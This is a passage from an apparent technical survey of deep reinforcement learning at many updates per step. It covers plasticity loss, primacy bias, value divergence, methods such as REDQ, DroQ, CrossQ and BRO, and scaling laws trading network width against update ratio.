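Plasticity is measured by how much the loss falls, so a fall from 1.0 to 0.2 gives a plasticity of 0.8. One study trained SAC on three DMC tasks with σ = 1, 4 and 8 and added random noise to the agent's observations. In the two harder tasks, plasticity fell most sharply at the start of training, and noise made the fall worse. On quadruped-run, most of the agents that never improved on random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity. On walker-run, an easier task, agents with lower plasticity did slightly better on average, so low plasticity does not always mean poor learning.

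The internal signs are even less reliable. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of several on-policy agents learning together, the standard method had more dormant units than an improved method (40–45% versus 10–18%) but also a higher feature rank, which the study attributes to noise from the dormant units. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites work that found no consistent relationship between plasticity and final parameter size, since a network with saturated units may not pass back enough gradient for its parameters to grow. In the study by Nauman and colleagues, the best predictor also varied by task. Dormant units were associated with poor returns on most DMC tasks, but gradient size was more informative on the dog tasks. *AltNet* (2025) concludes that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown.

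### Primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) proposed that agents overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. Replay makes this plausible, because the earliest samples enter the most batches. The damage can also compound, since an agent with a poor policy collects poor data.

Their priming experiment used SAC on quadruped-run, a DMC task with a four-legged body. After collecting 100 samples, the agent made 100,000 updates on them and then went back to the usual one update per step. It had not recovered after almost a million new samples, while an otherwise identical agent without priming learned normally.

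In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues tested whether a failing agent's data was to blame. They trained SAC on the same task with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its buffer to a new agent with freshly initialised networks and the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The data had contained enough information, but the first agent's networks could no longer learn from it.

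This result suggested resetting the agent's networks at regular intervals, which means replacing the parameters of some or all layers with new random values while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, Nikishin and colleagues reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an Atari agent that learns from images, they reset only the last of five layers, every 20,000 steps. With the best settings for each version, resets raised the average score by 26% for SPR, 31% for SAC and 34% for DrQ, an agent that learns DMC tasks from images. The benefit grew with the update-to-data ratio, and at σ = 32 resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

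The agent's performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the new network can train on everything in the replay buffer. Emptying the buffer at each reset seriously hurt performance. On cheetah-run, where SAC already learned reliably at σ = 32, resets did not help much. In one run on a task with rare rewards, DrQ reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts, but its value network learned nothing useful from them. With resets, DrQ learned an almost optimal policy on the same task.

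However, resets cause sudden drops in performance, which Kim and colleagues point out can be dangerous on a real machine. A reset also leaves the old samples in place, so the new network trains on the same uneven mix. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found signs of primacy bias at σ = 10 even with both resets and layer normalisation. It also reports that resetting more often can make the bias worse.

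### Which cause dominates

Nikishin and colleagues attributed the damage in their priming test to overfitting, while Hussing and colleagues ran a similar test and attributed it to inflated values. An agent that has simply overfitted its first samples should have accurate values for those samples and a small training loss. Hussing and colleagues found inflated values on exactly those samples, and in ordinary training at σ = 32 the loss rose along with the values. Their primed agents also learned eventually, although they needed many new samples. The two tests used different tasks and numbers of samples, so the later result does not prove that the original agent failed in the same way. But an agent's failure after priming is good evidence of overfitting only if its values stayed within a sensible range.

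The success of resets doesn't settle the question either, because a reset removes inflated values, dormant units, large parameters and memorised samples all at once. Nikishin and colleagues showed a run in which resets corrected diverging values. Nauman and colleagues found that resets often changed measures of overestimation and overfitting more than remedies designed for those problems did. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) still describes the reasons resets work as poorly understood.

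The results on overfitting are easier to reconcile with those on divergence, because Li and colleagues had normalised the last hidden layer's features in their agents to keep TD learning stable, much as Hussing and colleagues did to stop divergence. Their experiments therefore show what goes wrong at high ratios when divergence is largely under control. Even with normalisation, Hussing and colleagues' agent did slightly worse at σ = 32 than at σ = 8, and resetting only the policy network recovered a good part of the lost performance.

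*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated divergence from plasticity loss in 612 training runs. Most used SAC, and the networks were wide and had no normalisation. An automatic check stopped a run when its values or its loss exploded. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more than three quarters of the value network's units were dormant at σ = 16, yet the agents kept improving through 60,000 steps and the check stopped none of them. On Walker2d at σ = 4, the check stopped 31 of 64 runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

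Bu and colleagues then looked for early warnings at step 15,000, when the values in the doomed runs were typically still more than a hundred times smaller than at the end. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a run that the check later stopped above one that it did not, so that 0.5 is chance:

| Signal at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the average value estimate | 0.78 | 0.98 |
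| Fall in feature rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units did not predict that extra updates would stop helping. The fall in rank was almost as informative as the growth in values, but the two began at about the same time, so the fall in rank may be a side effect of the growth in values.

Dormant units can still do harm. On HalfCheetah, agents with periodic resets finished ahead in all six paired comparisons, and one run without resets, continued to 200,000 steps, ended below half its best return. The high rate of divergence also depends on the set-up. With networks of the usual width and smaller batches, the check stopped none of 24 Walker2d runs at σ = 16 within 40,000 steps. Stable training does not guarantee good learning either. At σ = 4, none of the 32 Walker2d runs with layer normalisation diverged, compared with 17 of the 32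 without it. But in the pairs where neither run diverged, the agents with layer normalisation earned only about a third as much reward as those without it.

Bordne and Biedenkapp reached a similar conclusion by tracking plasticity and the largest value estimates in the same runs. On quadruped-run with strong noise (σ = 4), plain SAC's value estimates diverged and the agent did not recover, whereas plasticity loss and overfitting tended to reduce performance gradually. The agents also struggled on humanoid-walk, but their value estimates did not diverge there, so divergence cannot explain every failure.

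Divergence can also cause plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier work in which fitting targets far from zero severely damaged a network's plasticity. In some of the primed agents Hussing and colleagues studied, the values dropped suddenly from very high to very low, the feature rank fell with them, and the agent sometimes did not recover. For SAC without normalisation, divergence is therefore the first thing to rule out at high ratios. Once the values are stable, overfitting and gradual plasticity loss become more likely explanations, and no study has established which matters more. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated bodies learning to move.

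### What to log

Several measurements together can narrow down the cause, though no single one identifies it. All the measurements in this table can be recorded during ordinary training except the test on random new targets and the test with a fresh network, which require extra training.

| What to log | Reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average value estimate and value loss on training batches | Both climb steeply, or values exceed the highest possible return | Diverging values |
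| Estimated value minus the discounted return the policy actually earns | Stays clearly above zero but levels off | Overestimation |
| TD error on training samples and on held-out samples | Training error falls while held-out error rises, with values in a sensible range | Overfitting to the buffer |
| TD error by age of sample | Low on the oldest samples, high on recent ones | Primacy bias |
| Dormant units, feature rank and parameter norm | They worsen while returns still improve | Unclear; measure plasticity directly |
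| Share of loss that a copy of the network can remove on random new targets | Falls well below that of a fresh network | Plasticity loss, possibly after divergence |
| Performance of a fresh network trained on the same buffer | Much better than the current agent | The network has failed, not the data; use the other rows to find out why |
| Performance of a fresh network trained on the same buffer | Just as poor | Poor data, or a problem that also affects the fresh network |

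## Methods that keep learning stable at many updates per step

Overestimation, divergence, overfitting and plasticity loss need different fixes, and most methods that allow many updates per step began as a fix for one of them. These methods usually build on SAC, which makes one update per step and trains two value networks.

### Ten value networks and a random pair

Agents that made many updates per step used to rely on a learned model of the environment for extra samples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, showed that real samples could be enough. Their algorithm, REDQ, reduces the errors in the targets by training ten value networks that start from different random parameters. After each action, it goes through these steps:

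1. It draws a batch of 256 samples from the replay buffer and picks two of its ten target networks at random.
2. It computes a target for each sample from the lower of the two estimates, r + γ min(Q̄ᵢ(s′, a′), Q̄ⱼ(s′, a′)), plus SAC's usual bonus for randomness.
3. It moves all ten value networks towards the same targets, and each target network slightly towards its own value network.
4. It repeats the first three steps until it has made 20 updates. Then it updates the policy once, towards actions that the ten networks rate highly on average.

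The size of the ensemble and the number of networks in the minimum have separate effects. Chen and colleagues proved, for a simplified version that stores values in a table, that the average bias of a new target depends only on how many networks enter the minimum, assuming that the networks' errors are independent and average zero. In the earlier example, with two equally good actions and errors of plus or minus 1, the bias is +0.5 with one network, −0.125 with two, −0.53 with three and almost −1 with ten. Taking the minimum of the whole ensemble would cause severe underestimation. A larger ensemble leaves this bias unchanged but makes the average of the networks' estimates less noisy. The proof is only a guide to the real algorithm, because networks that train on the same targets are unlikely to make independent errors.

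Less noise in the value estimates matters because errors change which action the policy prefers only if they differ between actions. REDQ's bias was small, negative and nearly uniform for most of training, whereas SAC's bias at 20 updates per step was uneven and fluctuated.

The tests used four benchmark tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which simulated bodies learn to move forward. SAC at one update per step needed 771,000 environment steps to score 5,000 on Ant, a four-legged body, while REDQ needed 153,000. The reduction in steps was largest on the one-legged Hopper, where REDQ needed 116,000 steps to score 3,500 and SAC needed 933,000. It was smallest on the two-legged Walker2d, where REDQ needed 141,000 steps to reach the same score and SAC needed 440,000.

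More updates alone did not produce these savings. On Ant, SAC improved slightly at 5 and 10 updates per step but became much worse at 20, where REDQ did best. SAC at σ = 20 could diverge completely if it began updating with very little data, so all the agents first collected 5,000 samples with random actions. REDQ was also less sensitive to how often the policy was updated. Updating the policy 20 times per step instead of once always hurt SAC, but it made REDQ slightly better on two tasks and worse on the other two.

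Some randomness in the targets may also help. When Chen and colleagues averaged the target over all 45 possible pairs of networks, the targets were less noisy, but the agent did worse on Ant and Hopper. They suggest that the noise limits early overfitting or encourages exploration.

REDQ needs fewer samples than SAC but much more training. It makes about 30 million updates to individual value networks before it scores 5,000 on Ant, compared with 1.5 million for SAC. For each environment step it saves, REDQ makes about 45 more of these updates.

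### Two networks with dropout

In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to get the benefits of the ensemble with less computation. In their view, picking a random pair of networks builds uncertainty about the parameters into the target. Dropout can do something similar within one network by switching off a random share of its units on every pass.

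The DroQ agent has only two value networks, both with dropout and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs so that their average and spread are the same for every sample. The target uses the lower of the two networks' estimates, each computed with some units switched off by dropout. DroQ otherwise follows REDQ, including the 20 updates per step.

DroQ needed about as many samples as REDQ. Their learning curves overlapped on Walker2d and Ant, while DroQ did better on Hopper and REDQ did slightly better on Humanoid. On the harder tasks, Ant and Humanoid, removing either dropout or layer normalisation clearly lowered returns and increased the bias. Using one dropout network, evaluated twice to form the minimum, also worked less well than using two.

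On Ant, DroQ took 0.95 seconds to complete one environment step and its 20 updates on an Nvidia Tesla K80 graphics processor, compared with 2.34 seconds for REDQ. DroQ also needed about a third as much memory. With its ensemble reduced to three networks, REDQ ran about as fast as DroQ but earned lower returns on every task except Hopper, where the two were comparable.

### Resets on a schedule of updates

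REDQ and DroQ train the same networks throughout. D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, replaced the networks at intervals and made about ten times as many updates as usual. Their method addresses plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn. They argue that each update reduces this ability, so at a high replay ratio the network loses it before the agent has collected enough data.

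SR-SAC, D'Oro and colleagues' version of SAC, differs from earlier work on resets mainly in its schedule. Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC every 200,000 environment steps. D'Oro and colleagues fixed the number of updates between resets, so doubling σ halves the number of steps between them. The SR-SAC implementation in the nnabla-rl software library resets the networks and the optimizer every 2.56 million updates by default. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, the paper that introduced BRO, used SR-SAC at σ = 32 as a baseline. At that ratio, the library's default means a reset every 80,000 steps. Under the older schedule, the networks would receive 6.4 million updates between resets.

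Frequent resets discard most of the training. In a run of a million steps at σ = 32, the agent makes about 32 million updates and resets 12 times, so its final networks are trained with only the last 1.3 million updates. The discarded networks are still useful because the agent used them to collect samples that later networks learn from. D'Oro and colleagues also stress the importance of online learning, in which new samples arrive throughout training.

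Performance improved significantly on both DMC and the 26 games of Atari 100k, with the best results at the time for agents without a learned model. Two later agents with larger networks have since surpassed these results. BRO outperformed SR-SAC on continuous control, and BBF, the agent from *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached human-level scores on Atari 100k.

### Resetting several agents in turn

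Performance still drops after each reset. Kim and colleagues avoid these drops by training several complete agents that share one replay buffer and resetting them in turn. If the number of updates between resets stays fixed, an agent that needs a reset every 400,000 steps at σ = 1 needs one every 100,000 steps at σ = 4. With two agents, the method resets one of them every 50,000 steps, and the other has always had time to recover.

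At each step, every agent proposes an action. The value network that has gone longest without a reset rates the proposals, because a recently reset network would give inaccurate ratings. The method then picks a proposal at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its rating. For example, if the exponent is the rating itself, proposals rated 9, 8.5 and 3 have probabilities of about 62%, 38% and 0.2%. A newly reset agent rarely acts at first, and acts more often as its proposals improve.

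On average, this ensemble outperformed the basic agent and ordinary resets on nine DMC tasks, the 26 Atari games and five tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that require exploration. It did so even at low ratios, where ordinary resets help little. In a test with a safety constraint, it earned more reward than ordinary resets and violated the constraint less often.

Each agent needs its own updates, so three agents require about three times as much computation per environment step as one. Some of the gain may come from having several agents rather than from the resets, since differently trained agents can explore more widely and correct one another's mistakes.

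### Less redundant features

The methods so far mainly protect the value estimates, which depend on the features that the agent extracts from each state. Better features can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. When Chen and colleagues gave REDQ extra features from a separately trained network, it needed 106,000 steps instead of 153,000 to score 5,000 on Ant, and 134,000 instead of 255,000 on Humanoid. They helped little on Hopper and Walker2d, which REDQ already learned quickly without the extra features.

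R2R2, the method of Song and colleagues, counters the encoder's overfitting at high ratios in agents that use self-predictive learning. In these agents, an additional network predicts the next state's features from the current features and the action. R2R2 adds its penalty on redundant features to the prediction loss. For d features and a batch of B samples, the penalty is

L = 1/(d(d − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} C_ij², where C_ij = 1/(B − 1) · Σ_b z_bi z_bj

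Here z_bi is the value of feature i for sample b. C_ij is far from zero when features i and j tend to rise and fall together or keep large values across the batch, so the penalty pushes the encoder towards features that carry different information. Another term stops the features from collapsing to constants.

Similar penalties in computer vision first subtract each feature's average over the batch. Song and colleagues argue against doing this in self-predictive learning, which in theory finds the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of transition probabilities between states. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so one of these eigenvectors has the same value for every state, and subtracting the average removes it. They acknowledge that the network's bias parameters could restore it, so they argue only that subtracting the average makes learning harder.

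At σ = 20, R2R2 raised the normalised score of the TD7 agent from 1.02 to 1.32 on seven difficult DMC tasks with humanoid and dog bodies, a larger gain than the 22% across all 11 tasks in the study. TD7 already has an encoder, so R2R2 adds no networks to it. Song and colleagues also added an encoder and self-predictive learning to SimbaV2, a recent agent with strong normalisation. This combination set a new state of the art on continuous control even without R2R2, and adding R2R2 raised its score further, to 1.38.

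### The same savings at one update per step

*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek et al., 2024) changed SAC's value networks and matched or outperformed REDQ and DroQ on most tasks with only one update per step. This result is the strongest evidence that extra updates do not explain all of these savings in environment interaction.

CrossQ relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over the batch. Hiraoka and colleagues had tried this at high ratios and found no improvement. Bhatt and colleagues attribute such failures to the target network. A value network trains on actions from the buffer, so its accumulated averages describe those actions. The target network copies these averages but evaluates actions from the current policy, which can be quite different.

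CrossQ has no target network. It joins the stored actions and the current policy's next actions into one batch and passes them through the value network together, so the batch normalization averages describe an equal mixture of the two. It then splits the outputs into predictions and next-state values, and computes the targets from the next-state values. The update treats the targets as fixed, as in SAC.

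Further experiments showed that both changes matter. With both batch normalisation and a target network, the agent learned nothing on half of the tasks. With neither, the value estimates diverged. Layer normalisation prevented divergence without a target network, but the agent learned more slowly than with batch normalisation.

Bhatt and colleagues compared the methods on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs for each. CrossQ and REDQ learned equally fast on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On Ant, REDQ was ahead at first, but CrossQ caught up. On Humanoid and HumanoidStandup, CrossQ was clearly better than all other agents. CrossQ made 300,000 updates per run, compared with 6 million for REDQ and DroQ.

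CrossQ makes one twentieth as many updates as DroQ and REDQ, but each update takes more arithmetic. Its value networks have layers of 2,048 units instead of 256, which multiplies the number of weights between two such layers by 64. For these weights, CrossQ does about three times as much arithmetic per environment step as DroQ and about two thirds as much as REDQ. It still finishes sooner, because a graphics processor can compute a wide layer in parallel, while 20 updates must run one after another.

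A smaller version of CrossQ, with layers of 256 units, took about as long to train as SAC and remained competitive with the full version on four of the six tasks. On those four tasks, a better algorithm provided much of the gain that earlier work had obtained from extra updates, with almost no extra training time.

CrossQ also complicates the explanation for REDQ's success, because it earned at least as much reward even though its value estimates were often more biased. SAC's original networks may have needed low bias to learn stably at 20 updates per step, but low bias does not by itself determine how fast an agent learns.

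### Raising the ratio again

CrossQ's results at one update per step did not show whether it could also benefit from more updates. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) tested this on 15 DMC tasks in *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*. The original CrossQ learned well on some tasks but slowly or unstably on others, and more updates per step could make these problems worse. In the runs that went badly, the bias of the value estimates fluctuated or exploded. CrossQ's weights also grew much larger than SAC's, which lowers the effective learning rate in a network with normalisation.

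Palenicek and colleagues therefore added weight normalisation, which keeps the size of the weights fixed without restricting what the batch-normalised layers can compute. With this change, the agent learned faster each time they raised the ratio σ, from 1 to 2, 5 and 10.

At σ = 10 and without resets, it outperformed SAC with resets at σ = 32. It was also competitive with BRO, matching or outperforming it on most of the humanoid and dog tasks but doing worse on hopper-hop and on pendulum-swingup, a task with rare rewards. The BRO results came from its developers' published data, so small gaps between the two agents may reflect differences in set-up.

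A better algorithm and extra updates can therefore complement each other, but the gain from extra updates has to be measured separately for each algorithm. A curve fitted to SAC is a poor guide to how much CrossQ would gain from the same increase in σ. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the research on the normalisation itself.

### Samples and running time

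Bhatt and colleagues timed four of the agents on the same machine, with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor. The last column of this table gives their times for 300,000 environment steps on Ant:

| Method | Updates per step | Value networks trained | Steps to a stated score, or other result | Minutes on Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 | 2 | 771,000 steps to 5,000 on Ant | 15 |
| REDQ | 20 | 10 | 153,000 steps to 5,000 on Ant | 55 |
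| DroQ | 20 | 2 | Overlaps with REDQ on Ant | 70 |
| SR-SAC | 32 | 2, with regular resets | Significant improvement on DMC | – |
| Reset ensemble with SAC | Several | 2 per agent | Better than ordinary resets on DMC | – |
| TD7 with R2R2 | 20 | Same as TD7 | 22% higher score than TD7 on 11 tasks | – |
| CrossQ | 1 | 2, with wider layers | Behind REDQ early on Ant, level later | 22 |
| CrossQ with weight normalisation | Up to 10 | 2 | Better than SAC with resets on 15 DMC tasks | – |

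DroQ took longer than REDQ on Ant in this comparison, although Hiraoka and colleagues had found DroQ more than twice as fast. The two teams used different hardware and software. Newer software can train ten small networks in parallel, which may have removed most of the extra computing time REDQ's ensemble needed.

Such differences can determine whether extra updates save time. At the speeds measured on the older K80 processor, REDQ would need about 99 hours to score 5,000 on Ant, while SAC would need roughly 18 hours if one update takes a twentieth as long as 20. At the speeds measured on the RTX 3090, REDQ would need about 28 minutes and SAC about 40. These estimates are approximate because they combine step counts and running times from different papers, whose settings differ somewhat. On the newer machine, REDQ's additional training makes each environment step take about 3.5 times as long,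 but REDQ needs only a fifth as many steps. Extra updates could therefore save time on this task even though the simulator runs quickly.

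## Larger networks as another use of computation

CrossQ learned quickly at one update per step partly because its value networks had layers eight times as wide as SAC's. Enlarging the value network is a second way to save environment steps by using more computation. Each update requires more arithmetic, but the agent makes the same number of updates and, if the batch size is also unchanged, uses each sample as often as before.

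A value network uses one set of parameters to estimate values for a huge number of states and actions. When a small network corrects its estimate for one state, it also shifts its estimates for other states that share the same features, and TD learning then carries these errors into later targets. A larger network can represent more separate features, so it can correct one value while disturbing the others less. The agent therefore needs fewer samples.

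Extra width and extra updates also differ in how much time and memory they need. A graphics processor computes a wide layer in parallel, while updates have to run one after another, as seen in CrossQ's running times. Doubling the width of the hidden layers roughly quadruples the number of weights, but it adds little running time until the processor is fully occupied. Fu and colleagues describe choosing between more updates and more width as a choice between sequential and parallel computation. Raising σ lengthens training but needs hardly any extra memory, while a wider network needs more memory. Extra depth is harder to parallelize because layers run one after another, and earlier work had found it less useful than width in TD learning.

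### Size against updates in BRO

BRO's developers compared the two directly. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, they trained value networks of five sizes, from 0.55 million to 26.3 million parameters, at five ratios from σ = 1 to σ = 15. They used five DMC tasks and five robot manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, with ten seeds each. Network size had a much stronger effect on performance than σ, although the gains levelled off at about 5 million parameters. Three of their comparisons show the difference in running time:

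| Larger network | Smaller network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million parameters, σ = 1 | A small network, σ = 15 | Larger network clearly better, in a third of the time |
| 5 million parameters, σ = 1 | 1 million parameters, σ = 15 | Larger network better, in a fifth of the time |
| 26 million parameters, σ = 5 | 0.55 million parameters, σ = 15 | Larger network much better, in about the same time |

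The standard version of BRO has about 5 million parameters in its value network and makes ten updates per step. BRO (Fast) has the same network but makes two updates per step. Across 40 tasks, BRO (Fast) performed 400% better than a SAC agent that also made two updates per step, and took about as long to train, although its value network was about seven times the usual size for SAC. Standard BRO exceeded 80% of the maximum score on 33 of the 40 tasks within a million steps, while SR-SAC did so on 18 despite making 32 updates per step.

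Extra updates still helped large networks, but with diminishing returns. The three changes that hurt standard BRO most were reducing σ from 10 to 1, shrinking the network, and restoring SAC's use of the lower of two value estimates. Reducing σ from 2 to 1 made no significant difference to BRO (Fast). The best agents in the comparison combined a large network with a high σ.

Enlarging the network works only if learning stays stable. The developers tested BRO with three kinds of value network on the DMC tasks with a simulated dog. BRO's own network, which applies layer normalisation after every fully connected layer, reached an average return of 764. A plain network reached 167, and one with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, reached 74. The average value estimate was 58 for BRO's own network, 120,000 for the plain network and 154 for the one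 with spectral normalisation. The discounted return on these tasks cannot exceed 100, so the plain network had clearly diverged.

BRO's performance also depends on more than its network. SAC reached at most about a quarter of the maximum score with any of the networks and sizes tested, while BRO reached more than 90%. BRO also adds periodic resets, weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and a separate policy for optimistic exploration, which tries actions whose values are uncertain, among other changes. Some of these additions matter less as the network grows. Optimistic exploration, smaller batches and predicting a range of possible returns helped at 1 million and 5 million parameters but not at 26 million. Resets still helped at that size, although the largest network came close to standard BRO without them. Enlarging the policy network did not improve performance and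 sometimes reduced it.

Two other agents rely on large networks. BBF reached superhuman scores on Atari 100k, and *Bigger, Better, Faster* attributes this to larger networks for estimating values, combined with other design choices that let them learn from few samples. Some of these choices do not carry over to continuous control. BRO's developers tried targets that add up several real rewards before using the network's own estimate, which had worked on Atari, and saw no improvement. They suspect the difference is due to how often rewards occur. Like BRO, SimbaV2 builds on SAC and uses a regularised network with shortcuts between layers. Fu and colleagues chose both agents for their study because they had scaled well to large networks.

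### Poor targets from small networks

To find out why small networks need more data, Fu and colleagues measured how well networks of different widths generalise. They periodically ran the current policy in a second copy of the environment with a different random seed, and stored the samples in a buffer that the agent never trained on.

On h1-crawl, a task with a simulated humanoid robot, wider networks had lower TD errors on both training and held-out samples. Larger batches lowered the training error at every width, but in networks with layers of 256 or 512 units, the held-out error stopped falling or rose as the batches grew. Wider networks could use much larger batches before this happened.

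Fu and colleagues call this effect TD-overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network memorises its training data, and a larger network can memorise more. That does not fit these results, because the wider networks did better on both sets of samples. Their explanation involves the moving targets of TD learning:

1. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so each update moves the network more directly towards its current targets.
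2. In a small network, fitting these targets also changes the values of other states and actions, because they share features.
3. The target network copies the changes, so the next targets are wrong in new places.
4. The value network then fits the new targets just as directly, and its error on held-out samples can grow.

The one-parameter value function in the earlier example of divergence is an extreme case because it could not raise one value without raising the other. A smaller batch adds noise, which limits the damage because the network fits its poor targets less closely.

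To test whether the targets were the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a second value network alongside the main one. This passive critic learned to predict the main network's targets but did not affect them or the agent's actions. The team could therefore vary the width of the main network, which produced the targets, separately from the width of the passive critic, which learned from them.

When a main network with 512 units per layer produced the targets, even a passive critic with 2,048 units per layer had a high held-out error. On h1-crawl, its error fell slowly or rose during training. When a main network with 2,048 units per layer produced the targets, passive critics with only 512 or 1,024 fitted them well, and their held-out error fell. On several tasks, widening the main network lowered the error much more than widening the passive critic did.

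This is good evidence that the main problem is in the targets, and that a small network's limited ability to fit them matters less. It does not directly show that a large network's targets are closer to the true values, because the experiment measured each passive critic against the targets it was learning to predict, and some targets may be easier to predict. The main networks also trained different policies, which collected different samples.

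The result affects the choice of batch size. At a fixed width, the best batch size falls as σ rises, as Rybkin and colleagues had found. It also rises with the number of parameters N, up to a limit:

B(σ, N) = a_B / [σ^α_B · (1 + b_B · N^−β_B)]

For h1-crawl at σ = 1, the fitted rule gives a batch size of roughly 330 for a network with 2.5 million parameters and 1,400 for one with 40 million. The reuse count equals the batch size at this σ, so the larger network also benefits from using each sample about four times as often. When each network uses its best batch size, the gains from width and reuse are therefore not completely separate.

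The effects of σ and N multiply in this rule, so a team can search over batch size and σ at one width, then over batch size and width at one σ. This takes much less computation than testing every combination of the three. The rule's predictions are off by about 49% on average, but a wide range of batch sizes works nearly as well as the best one. The default learning rate of 0.0003 stayed within the good range for all the network sizes and ratios that Fu and colleagues tested.

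### Dividing computation between width and updates

Fu and colleagues then added network size to the law for σ:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

D is again the number of environment steps needed to reach a chosen return. The constant a replaces the β of the earlier law, and β is now the exponent for network size. The second term is the data that more updates can save, and the third is the data that a larger network can save. Because the terms are added, going from one update per step to two saves the same number of steps at every network size under this law. That saving is a larger share of the total for a large network, which needs fewer steps.

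Most of the evidence comes from BRO. In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained it on three humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench and on humanoid-stand from DMC. They tested every combination of σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 with layer widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, using several batch sizes and at least five seeds for each. On humanoid-stand, they also tested a width of 128. For 13 other DMC tasks, they reused runs from BRO's developers. They trained SimbaV2 on only two of the humanoid tasks and fitted the same form of batch-size rule to those results.

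They fitted the law to the results on the four main tasks and tested it on new settings. Its average error was 10.0% on the settings used for the fit, 14.9% on settings between them (such as σ = 3 or a width of 720), and 18.0% on settings beyond the original grid (σ = 16 or a width of 4,096). The law describes the overall trend well, but it cannot reliably rank two settings whose data requirements differ by 10%.

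The fitted constants vary widely between tasks. The next table uses them to compare two ways of doubling the arithmetic per environment step, starting from σ = 1 and 2.5 million parameters:

| Task | Steps needed at the start | D_min | Saved by doubling σ | Saved by doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1-crawl | 600,000 | 51,000 | 5% | 15% |
| h1-pole | 1,100,000 | 9,000 | 8% | 10% |
| h1-stand | 440,000 | 214,000 | 14% | 17% |
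| humanoid-stand | 730,000 | 15,000 | 14% | 4% |

On three of the tasks, using a larger network saves more environment interaction than doing extra updates, but on humanoid-stand it saves much less. The measured results on humanoid-stand agree with the fit, since a width of 2,048 did worse than 1,024 at low σ.

The fitted values of D_min also provide little information about the true minimum. On h1-pole, the fitted minimum is less than 1% of the steps needed at the start. The agent would have to make more than three million updates per step before the σ term shrank to the size of D_min.

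The law also gives the best division of computation. Fu and colleagues take the total to be proportional to σ·N·D(σ, N), which leaves out batch size. A 1% increase in σ and a 1% increase in N then add the same amount of arithmetic per step. At the best division, both must also save the same number of steps, because otherwise the agent could save more by shifting computation from one to the other. This condition is

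α·(a/σ)^α = β·(b/N)^β

The best N therefore grows as σ raised to the power α/β. Combining this with a limit of D₀ environment steps gives the cheapest setting that stays within the limit:

σ* = a·[(1 + α/β)/(D₀ − D_min)]^(1/α)

N* = b·[(1 + β/α)/(D₀ − D_min)]^(1/β)

Both grow without limit as D₀ approaches D_min, just as σ did when it was the only quantity being chosen. This solution is unique if at least one of the two exponents is below 1.

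BRO's standard setting comes close to this optimum. The best network for σ = 10 has about 5.8 million parameters with the constants fitted to seven DMC tasks of medium difficulty, and about 4.3 million with those for six hard tasks, while BRO has 4.9 million. For σ = 2, the same calculation gives 0.9 million and 1.6 million, far fewer than BRO (Fast) has. The law gives the same weight to an operation in a wider layer and an operation in an extra update. If running time matters more than the number of operations, the network should be larger than the law's optimum, which makes BRO (Fast) a reasonable choice. These DMC constants are less certain than those for the four main tasks, because BRO's developers used a batch size of 128 in all the runs.

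Fu and colleagues also compared their recommended settings with simpler strategies at computing budgets outside the fit. Agents that used extra computation only to raise σ needed 1.26 times as much data on average as agents with the recommended settings, and those that used it only to widen the network needed 1.11 times as much. The medians were 1.18 and 1.11, so a few bad cases account for part of the difference between the two strategies. Fu and colleagues' blog post about the work swaps the averages, giving 11% more data for raising σ and 26% more for enlarging the network. The paper's figures are more consistent with its advice to enlarge the network first and raise σ only mildly.

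On many tasks, Fu and colleagues found that a broad range of widths and ratios performed nearly equally well, which makes the single best combination hard to predict. On h1-crawl, they trained at least 50 seeds for each setting and still could not predict the best σ or the best width for a given total budget. They could predict how to split the budget between computation and environment steps. Rybkin and colleagues could predict the best σ because their network size was fixed. When both can change, a team can choose a higher σ or a wider network to suit its hardware and lose little performance.

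### When each sample trains the network only once

Extra updates are a realistic option only for agents that can reuse old samples. If an on-policy agent uses each sample once, extra computation can go only toward a larger network or more environment steps. A team at Google DeepMind studied this choice in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* by training agents in the games Starpilot and Craftax. The agents used A2C, an on-policy algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together.

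The team measured network size by M, the number of arithmetic operations spent on each environment step during training, so training for D steps takes C = M·D operations. At a fixed C, a smaller network trains on more steps but can learn less from them. The team chose six budgets from 10^15 to 10^18 operations and trained networks of several widths at each, with ten seeds per width. It then fitted a curve to the scores at each budget and took the peak as the best network size.

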